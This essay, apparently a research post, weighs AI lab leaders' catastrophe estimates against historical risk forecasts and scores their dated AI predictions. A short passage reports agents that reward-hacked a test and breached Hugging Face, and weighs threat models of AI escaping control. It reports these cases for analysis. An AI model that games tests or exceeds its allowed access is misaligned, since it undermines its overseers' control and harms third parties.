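On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted 6 to 7 megatons, but the explosion reached 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the usual explanation, that scientists had not realised how much the lithium fuel would add to the explosion. In most versions, they overlooked a reaction in lithium-7, the more common form of lithium.

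Bates and Chadwick (2024), both at Los Alamos, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that the laboratory's physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time, and that the estimated size of the reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when they simulated the bomb with modern software, the lithium-7 reactions contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own software. Seventy years later, with far better tools, Bates and Chadwick can still only guess why the estimate was wrong. They suggest the mistake may have been in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure.

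The designers' range was much better than their best estimate. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, write that the 15 megatons were "not a total surprise". The scientific staff in the Pacific had asked Los Alamos for the device's largest possible yield, and a message 11 days before the test gave an upper limit close to the actual yield. The task force used the most probable yield to protect equipment and the maximum to protect people. William Ogle, who led the scientists in the field, didn't trust even the maximum. He set aircraft distances for a yield above 15 megatons, which may have saved their crews.

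Those precautions did not protect the nearby atolls, where fallout overexposed about 665 residents to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton bomb in the same series produced a cloud of similar height and width. The planners were supposed to keep inhabited islands out of the sector where dangerous fallout might land. The high-altitude winds then differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees in the wrong direction, which was an ordinary error for such forecasts. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the Defense Department, so both had some reason to defend the bomb's designers. However, their account blames the task force's planning instead, which doesn't make the government look any better.

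The physicists did well on ignition partly because they only had to show that the danger stayed below a limit, and they could make every doubtful assumption as pessimistic as possible. Predicting Bravo's yield required an accurate central estimate of something new. A lab leader's p(doom) is the same kind of estimate, and there is no equation for turning pessimistic assumptions into a trustworthy upper limit on it.

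### Reactors

By the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know how often a reactor's core would melt. This had never happened in a large commercial reactor, so the AEC could only estimate the frequency. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC safety adviser, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, and Saul Levine of the AEC then spent three years and $3 million on the estimate. They traced the sequences of pump, valve and power failures that could lead to a meltdown and combined the probabilities of the individual failures (American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

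The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, just after taking over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work. The study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In a history, the NRC concedes that the study's executive summary presented the low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

In 1978, a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study. The panel could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the error bounds were "greatly understated", according to an NRC summary (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1978). Lewis repeated this in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report (*Nuclear Reactors*) and said he believed Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty. The commission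 then withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate (NRC). Two months later, in March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a review with links to the industry, had reached a more reassuring conclusion. It compared the panel's findings with those of EPRI, the electricity companies' research institute, and concluded that the 1 in 20,000 estimate was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12 and could be too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most.

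Reactors have since run long enough to check these figures against the accident record. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the Rasmussen study's estimate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, so the risk when Rasmussen's team was working may have been ten times what it calculated.

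With only three accidents, luck could explain part of the gap. The count also includes Soviet and Japanese reactors, while the study covered only American ones. If the study's estimate had been right, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4%. If the true rate had been 12 times lower, as Science Applications thought most likely, that chance would have been about 1 in 25,000. The record is therefore only moderate evidence against Rasmussen's estimate, but very strong evidence against the industry's lower one.

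The kinds of accident are more informative than the count. Benjamin and colleagues judge that only Fukushima came from a danger the study had covered, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the study predicted. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was wrong. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that risk analysts of the time did not model. Rasmussen's team estimated the risk from the failures it had considered fairly accurately, but its total was too low because there were other failures it had not thought of.

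### The space shuttle

NASA's managers made a much larger error. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

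Past flights provided plenty of evidence against that figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that with great care engineers might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. The shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that these figures were for unmanned rockets, and that with a crew aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

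Managers also treated earlier flights that had survived damage as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on those flights, in one case through a third of a seal's radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three, because seals in tests failed only when the erosion was three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

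The contrast between gloomy engineers and cheerful managers is less tidy for the shuttle's main engines, for which Feynman collected separate estimates:

| Who estimated | Chance of engine failure per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

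The engine's builders estimated a risk of failure about 33 times lower than NASA's own engineers did, and the highest estimate came from a consultant outside both organisations. Closeness to the hardware therefore can't fully explain the differences. The builders also had the most to lose from a high estimate, and the consultant presumably had the least, which fits the order of their estimates.

Feynman based his own estimate on the engine's test record, using a calculation anyone at NASA could have done. The engine had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three failures came in the second half, after engineers had fixed many early faults. He guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission lasts about 500 seconds, so that works out to one surprise in 500 missions for each engine, not counting known but unsolved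 problems.

NASA later found that the engineers had been too optimistic as well. In 2011, its safety office used what it had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk of the early ones. It put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a Florida Today article quoted in Pearlman (2011), *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. A published version of the analysis gives 1 in 12 for the first flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell significantly only after disasters such as Challenger and the loss of Columbia in 2003 had revealed those causes.

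The flight record alone can't show that the engineers were wrong. NASA lost its first shuttle on the 25th flight. If the risk on each flight is p, the probability of that is

(1 − p)^24 × p.

The chance of 24 safe flights followed by a loss on the 25th, Challenger's last, is 0.80% if the risk per flight is 1 in 10 and 0.79% if it is 1 in 100, so this record gives almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.001%, about 800 times smaller. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, but the shuttle had become safer over that time. The case for 1 in 10 rests on NASA's later model of what could have gone wrong. If that model is right, there was only an 8% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely.

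A more careful study before Challenger would have helped only partly. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the actual risk at the time was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found, because analysts would have missed or underrated the dangers that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. At least one early analyst, named Weatherwax, did better, putting the risk at 1 in 35, according to their chart of past predictions.

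### An estimate that was far too high

NASA had made the opposite mistake with Apollo, overestimating the risk. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) reports that a NASA analysis put the moon programme's chance of success below 5%. Another estimate was that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. Apollo then landed six crews on the moon and lost nobody in space, although three astronauts died in a fire on the ground.

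The estimates may have been sound when analysts made them. Jones reports that the fire led to an intense focus on safety, and people who believe a project will probably kill someone have good reason to change it. A warning about AI could look too pessimistic in the same way if people heeded it.

NASA's administrator responded to the analysis by stopping numerical risk estimates, because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Jones blames this decision for a shuttle design that gave the crew no way to escape during launch. The decision also affected which estimates survived. If an organisation stops its analysts when their figures are alarming but not when they are reassuring, the estimates left on record will be too low, even if the analysts are unbiased.

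### Two tests of sincerity

Low public estimates can come from dishonesty or from self-deception. To tell which, researchers need evidence of what people privately believed.

Commercial interest distorted what Exxon told the public, but not what its scientists calculated. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the projections the scientists recorded in company documents between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the measure, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. In public, the company cast doubt on climate models and on whether people were causing the warming.

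This is the best precedent for Coxon's claim that executives say less in public than they believe. It also shows that a company's private knowledge may add little. The projections were about as good as those of academic and government scientists, so an outsider could have learned the same thing from published research and ignored the company's statements.

The bankers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crisis appear to have believed in the securities they were selling. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) traced the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers in that business. If they had known that house prices were about to collapse, they could have sold their own homes or put off buying. On average they did neither between 2004 and 2006, and some groups increased their exposure to housing. The managers were no more cautious than lawyers or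 stock analysts who did not work with mortgages.

These managers had a strong financial interest in rising house prices and detailed knowledge of the loans, and they risked their own money on a belief that turned out to be wrong. The study shows why evidence of sincerity, such as Coxon's lost shares, can't establish that an estimate is accurate. A similar study of AI staff would be harder to interpret, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should still save for retirement.

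### Whether makers usually understate

| Danger | Makers' or operators' estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Practically impossible | Right |
| Castle Bravo's yield | 6–7 megatons, with an upper limit near 15 | 15 megatons |
| Reactor core melt | 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 5,000 |
| Losing a shuttle, managers | 1 in 100,000 per flight | 2 in 135 flights |
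| Losing a shuttle, engineers | 1 in 100 per flight | 2 in 135; about 1 in 10 at first, by NASA's later model |
| Apollo | Less than a 5% chance of success | No crew lost in space |

Understating the risk is the most common error in this list, but the list comes mainly from famous disasters. The history of rockets is a fairer sample because engineers recorded the successes too. Benjamin and colleagues used it to compare the total risk on early flights with the risk from known problems. The total was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were almost equal for the Delta, which engineers developed from an earlier rocket by replacing its unreliable parts.

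So engineers underestimate risk most when a system is new and they are rushing, and much less when they are improving something familiar. Frontier AI is new, and its developers say they are racing. Yet lab leaders give probabilities of disaster that would be high enough to ground any aircraft, even though this evidence would lead one to expect them to underestimate the risk and to keep their public figures low.

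### Two readings of the AI figures

One interpretation is that if commercial interest and familiarity usually push estimates down, a company that admits to a 10–25% chance of catastrophe must have strong reasons, so its figure deserves extra trust. The other is that this pattern doesn't apply to AI, because it comes from technologies with accident records. Anyone could see that a shuttle manager's figure was absurd by counting failed rockets. There is no such record of AI catastrophes, so a lab leader can say 1% or 50% without contradicting any data.

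The disagreement is over how often makers of a technology that will not cause a catastrophe would publicly give it a substantial chance of causing one. Suppose that 10% of makers whose technology will cause a catastrophe would publicly put the chance at 10% or more (all these figures are invented). If only 1% of the other makers would do so, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a listener who started with a 5% estimate of catastrophe should move to about 34%. If 5% of the others would do so, because the lack of any record means they risk little by it, the ratio is 2 and the listener should move only to about 10%.

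The lower ratio is easier to defend, because the estimates in the older cases had practical consequences that p(doom) does not. A shuttle manager who accepted a 1 in 10 risk would have had to stop the next launch. An AEC official who accepted a high chance of meltdown would have had trouble licensing reactors. Amodei's 10–25% has no end date and is not about any particular model, so he can repeat it without delaying a release. The closest equivalent to the managers' figure would be a company's estimate of the chance that its next model causes a disaster, and none of the lab leaders' well-known estimates is of that kind.

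Marks's impression that senior staff worry most is also the reverse of what Feynman found at NASA, where managers had to keep a launch schedule. AI executives might have seen something alarming. But several AI companies were founded by people who already feared the technology, so their most senior people would be the most worried whatever they had seen since.

The historical cases weaken the argument that lab leaders' numbers should be lowered because the leaders have something to sell. People who ran dangerous technologies generally sold them by calling them safe. But the cases don't justify raising the numbers either. Multiplying the odds by ten, the largest gap in the rocket data, would turn Amodei's 25% into 77%. Rasmussen's total was too low because it was the sum of a list of possible failures, and the list left some out. A p(doom) is a guess about the total risk, and the speaker may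 already have allowed for dangers nobody has thought of.

The pattern applies much better to what AI companies say about particular systems, where a worrying answer would cost the company money. A company that says a model is safe to release, or that an escape from a test environment did no lasting harm, is in the same position as NASA's managers when they assessed a seal that had burned a third of the way through. Feynman advised treating the erosion as "a clue that something was wrong", and outsiders can treat a reported AI incident the same way without knowing anyone's p(doom).

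## How lab leaders' checkable predictions about AI have turned out

Nobody can yet score a lab leader's p(doom), but lab leaders have also made predictions about AI with deadlines, some of which have passed. These predictions are the closest thing to a direct test of their judgment about AI. They are also easy to cherry-pick, because each leader has said enough in public for a critic or an admirer to find a quotation that supports their view.

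The table below therefore starts from someone else's list, *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects dozens of forecasts from that year and earlier, most of them unresolved when the list appeared. The table includes every forecast on that list by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, OpenAI or Anthropic that has a deadline and an outcome outsiders could check. The four rows with an asterisk come from other sources. They complete a forecast that the list quotes only in part, or cover jobs, danger or a well-known company goal. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, although the companies define it differently.

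| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Kind | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Capability | Mostly wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | June–September 2025 | Adoption | Missed; Anthropic reported it for its own code a year late |
| Amodei, March 2025* | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Adoption | Missed, on Anthropic's own figures |
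| Amodei, March 2025* | Models may reach Anthropic's third danger level | End of 2025 | Danger | Right |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "Very small discoveries", then "more significant" ones | 2026, then 2028 | Capability | Right; the larger ones came early |
| OpenAI, 2025* | An automated research intern (a goal) | September 2026 | Capability | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Capability | Not reached |
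| Anthropic, 2025 | AI at the level of Nobel winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Capability | Open |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI better than "almost all humans at almost all tasks" | 2027–28 | Capability | Open |
| Legg, 2025 | A 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Capability | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed" | January 2029 | Capability | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI that can invent a theory like relativity | 2028–30 | Capability | Open |
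| Amodei, 2025* | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 2030 | Economic effect | Open |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI may help cure all disease | About 2035 | Effect on society | Open |

Seven of the fourteen predictions have reached their deadlines or are within weeks of them. Four had dates that were too early, and three were right, if we accept OpenAI's assessment of its own goal. The correct predictions were mostly modest, about what "may" happen or about "very small" discoveries, while three of the four misses were confident claims about dramatic change.

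Even a list of predictions compiled by someone else is not a fair sample. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates twelve forecasts about 2025 from all kinds of people, and rates one correct, one partly correct and the rest false to some degree. Its author warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from AI. Forecasters outside the labs have often expected too little. A leader could avoid this problem by keeping a public record of every forecast and its result, but none of the five does. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done so for 69 forecasts since 2018, and it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

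The rule also excludes many statements that sound like forecasts but give no date, because they can never turn out to be wrong. Altman told Fortune he could imagine AI doing 30–40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future". In November 2026, Anthropic said it was close to a threshold of drastically faster progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

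### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's best-known prediction was right or badly wrong, depending on how one reads it. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's.

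| Whose code | What the figure counts | AI's share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code (an outside estimate) | About 50% | Autumn 2025 |
| Anthropic | Merged code | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Anthropic | "Contributions" | More than 90% | September 2026 |
| Google | New code | 75% | April 2026 |
| More than 500 organisations | Merged code, by developers' own estimates | 27% | Early 2026 |
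| Everyone on GitHub | Proposed changes started by AI agents | More than 40% | September 2026 |
| Widely used open-source packages | Changes whose authors declare AI use | 5% | July 2026 |

If he meant everyone's code, the prediction was wrong, and it still hadn't come true a year after its deadline. Developers surveyed by the software company DX estimated AI's share of their merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase) at 22% in late 2025 and 27.4% a quarter later (Reock, *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*). On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, agents started over 40% of proposed changes in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). Those figures exclude code that people wrote with AI's help and submitted themselves. The 5% in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026)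 is a minimum, because many programmers don't disclose their AI use. Google's 75% (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026) is the closest of these to 90%, and Google is itself an AI developer.

These measures hardly agree. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that figure to the last quarter of 2024, before Amodei spoke. That estimate is higher than what developers at the 500 organisations reported more than a year later. So the prediction was a long way off for the industry as a whole, but nobody can say exactly how far.

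If he meant Anthropic's code, AI's share rose more slowly than he predicted. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put that share at about 50% of merged code seven months after the talk, and probably closer to 90% if one-off scripts counted too. Anthropic reported more than 80% of merged code for May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its prospectus then gave more than 90% for September 2026. But as Montoro (2026) noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the prospectus did not define a "contribution" or specify how much of the code went into use without human changes.

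The size of the error depends on whether one measures it in months or as a ratio. The middle of Amodei's range was 4.5 months, and the first month for which Anthropic reported more than 90% came 18 months after the talk. That is 13.5 months late, or four times as long as he expected. A forecast of three years would have missed by more months (18) but by a smaller factor (two).

Another method is to score the probability Amodei seemed to give. Redwood's researcher reads the forecast as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. Since that didn't happen, Amodei's Brier score would be 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. A sceptic who had given a 25% chance would have scored 0.06. The sceptic put the chance of a miss at 75%, compared with Amodei's 35%, so the result favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of about 2. This counts against Amodei,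 but a single forecast with a ratio of 2 should not change anyone's opinion of him much.

How he handled the miss is more troubling than the miss itself. Seven months after the talk, he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood's researcher concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in his off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts, but should believe precise claims in Anthropic's official documents.

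Other staff were just as imprecise. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, the company's official count was above 80%. Anthropic says the gap arose because its leaders' estimates included scripts and experimental code, and because its own count misses some of Claude's work. If a company's leaders are this imprecise about something they can count, they are presumably even less precise when they say how likely civilisation is to end.

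### Dates for human-level AI

Musk has the worst record in the table. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human within a year. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, AI is far better than any person at some things, but not at everything. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on models, under human supervision. An AI smarter than any human at everything would have been leading far more of that work.

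Legg has hardly changed his forecast. For about fifteen years he has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028, which in 2025 he restated as "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". Keeping the same date for that long is less neutral than it looks. Suppose his original forecast included a 35% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 (an invented figure). Once that time had passed without AGI, the original forecast would have implied a chance by 2028 of only

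(50% − 35%) / (100% − 35%) = 23%.

To stay at 50%, he must have seen progress that more than doubled his estimate. If AGI arrives by 2028, that will be an impressive result for a forecast from around 2011, but a miss will count little against him because he put the chance at 50%.

OpenAI expected AI to make "very small" discoveries in 2026, but by the end of that year AI had solved long-open problems in mathematics. This is the clearest case in the table of a lab underestimating its own technology. OpenAI's research-intern goal is harder to judge. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and in September 2026 it said it had one. In November it estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Somebody could reasonably call that an intern,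 but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and chose who judged whether it was met. People also often set goals they expect to miss, so a goal isn't a forecast.

The next big test is Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. Some of this has already happened, and the argument in 2027 will probably be over the rest. If Anthropic judges the result as generously as Amodei judged the 90% prediction, it may declare success early.

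### Adoption and jobs

The labs predicted what AI would be able to do more accurately than how soon other people would use it. By late 2025, some teams at Anthropic got about 90% of their code from AI, so the capability had arrived almost when predicted. Most companies had access to similar models but changed their habits slowly. Reock notes that many programmers regard November and December 2025 as a turning point because the models improved so much, yet the share of AI-written code at the 500 organisations rose by only about five percentage points. He suspects that developers hadn't yet adapted their workflows or learned to trust the output.

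Economic effects take even longer to appear. The 29% share of code that Daniotti and colleagues attributed to AI came with a productivity gain of only 3.6%, according to Utrecht University. The gain may be much larger inside a lab. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic researchers, the typical respondent thought AI had made them four times as productive, though the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

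Amodei's jobs forecast is about these slower effects. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which means by 2030 at the latest. He was still answering questions about the forecast in July, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He had already explained at the Council on Foreign Relations why the losses might come late. He said AI makes programmers more productive while they still have to do the small parts of the work it can't, and job losses begin when it can do those parts too. If that explanation is right, a fairly healthy job market in 2026 is weak evidence against his forecast. But the forecast will be hard to refute even in 2030, because he said "could" and didn't attach a probability.

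### Warnings about danger

The five leaders have almost no record of tested predictions about AI's dangers, and their one clear success was narrow. Anthropic's third danger level applies to models that could let an unskilled person do specialist work towards a biological or chemical weapon. In March 2025 Amodei said the company's models might reach that level within the year. The Claude 4 models, which Contrary Research describes as the first to require that classification, came out in May. He was predicting how his own company would classify a product it was about to release, so the forecast reflects inside knowledge more than foresight.

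Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bolder prediction in 2025, that AI capable of causing billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as likely false because there was no strong sign of it. However, he predicted only that the capability would exist, not that a disaster would happen, and he may have been only a few months early. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws within weeks, and a criminal with the same model could presumably have exploited some of them.

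The fears behind older precautions have a mixed record. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 look exaggerated now. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months in 2022, partly because it was unsure the model was safe and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. A race followed, but no disaster came from the chatbot itself, so the worry about a race was the more accurate of the two. His account includes no dated forecast from 2022.

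The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best test so far of warnings that AI systems would escape their developers' control. OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, the company called the incident a "warning shot" in August. Altman was more guarded, telling Axios that he wouldn't treat it as one incident "that people can project all sorts of things onto".

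*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and five co-authors, predicted this kind of failure ten years before it happened. The paper described reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that its designers never intended. The OpenAI agents were looking for a better score on a test, so the mechanism matches closely. The July failure showed that reward hacking is not only a problem for toy systems.

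But neither the 2016 paper nor any of the five leaders since seems to have given a probability or a date for a breach like this one. Amodei said in his March 2025 talk that a developer has "no way to be sure" what a model will do, which is consistent with the breach, with almost any other accident, and with a year without one. The breach also resembles only the early part of the feared catastrophe. The models broke rules to pass a test, and OpenAI found no plan to seize power behind it. The breach should make a listener more confident that capable models will sometimes pursue goals in ways their developers forbid. It does not settle whether people would fail to stop a far stronger model, and in July people did stop the agents.

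Newer warnings are no easier to score. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in September about "sovereign agents" whose software would not be in any one place where a human could "pull the plug". People could recognise this if it happened, but the warning lacks the year and probability that would make it a proper forecast.

### From capability to catastrophe

The best argument for trusting capable forecasters on catastrophe is that, for years, most people who dismissed the danger did so because they thought powerful AI was far away or impossible. In 2019, Amodei and his colleagues were extrapolating from models that could barely write a paragraph. By his account, they expected that within five years such models would be earning billions of dollars and helping people write code. They were broadly right when many experts disagreed. If the sceptics' main reason for dismissing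 the danger was wrong, their low estimates of catastrophe should also get less weight.

The labs' record of predicting AI capabilities can justify a large change in a listener's probability of catastrophe, even if the labs have no special insight into anything else. Suppose a listener sees a 20% chance that AI becomes capable of a takeover, and a 10% chance that such an AI would have unintended goals and people would fail to stop it. The chance of catastrophe is then 2%. If the labs' record persuades the listener to raise the first probability to 80%, the chance of catastrophe rises to 8%, without the listener adopting any of the labs' views on alignment or government.

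The best argument against trusting lab leaders' catastrophe estimates because of this record is that capabilities are unusually easy to forecast. Researchers can measure how models improve with more computing power and data, project the trend, and check the result every few months. Nobody has a comparable trend for alignment or for how governments will react. Anthropic itself wrote that it is "least certain about" how the alignment problem will be solved, or fail to be, if AI begins building its own successors. The labs' forecasts were also worst where the outcome depended on other people, as it does with catastrophe. They foresaw what their models would soon do but misjudged how quickly programmers elsewhere would change how they worked.

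That mistake could mean a lab leader's p(doom) is too high or too low. If institutions change more slowly than lab leaders expect, companies will take longer to give AI control of anything important, which lowers the risk, but governments will also take longer to regulate it, which raises the risk.

Skill at predicting AI capabilities doesn't seem to have carried over much to estimating the risk of catastrophe. Musk's capability forecasts were much worse than Amodei's, yet the two men give similar probabilities of catastrophe. Redwood's researcher thinks Amodei's dates are hype and doesn't expect full automation of research engineering at the leading lab until around 2032, but he still puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over within ten years at about 20%. If better capability forecasters also judged the danger better, their estimates should differ from those of worse forecasters, but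 these three estimates are similar.

The record does support one correction, which is to lengthen the time horizon. Leaders' confident dates have mostly been too early, so a catastrophe they expect within a decade may be further away than they think. If Evan Hubinger's 10% really applied to the next twenty years, and the risk were the same every year, the chance over the next ten would be about 5%. The total risk over the twenty years would still be 10% unless people used the extra time to reduce it.

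## What forecasters outside the labs estimate, and why they differ

Typical estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from about 0.1% to 70% across groups outside the leading AI companies. Most groups with some claim to expertise give less than the 10–25% typical of lab leaders. If the lab leaders' estimates are higher because of what they have seen at work, outsiders should adjust their own estimates towards them. Outsiders have less reason to adjust if the gap comes from who chooses to work at a lab, or from assumptions people held before joining.

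### AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question, which set no time limit, asked how likely AI progress was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

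The mean is three times the median because some researchers are extremely worried. Half of them said 5% or less, so that half added at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must have averaged at least

(16.2 − 2.5) / 0.5 = 27%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Lab leaders are therefore more worried than the typical researcher, but thousands of people in the field who don't run AI companies probably give figures similar to the leaders'.

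Wording also affected these answers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. On the wording that produced 51%, the median was at least 10%, twice the figure usually reported. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every job they put the 50% date at 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close.

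The sample may also overrepresent worried researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the survey went to about 20,000 researchers, so roughly 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from a doomer's perspective. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but sceptics within any group could still have been more likely to ignore the invitation.

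Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, far fewer than named misuse or misinformation. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a flood of fake news is certain could easily name the fake news.

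### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war and other dangers. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. The organisers rewarded people for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but after months of debate neither group had changed the other's estimates much.

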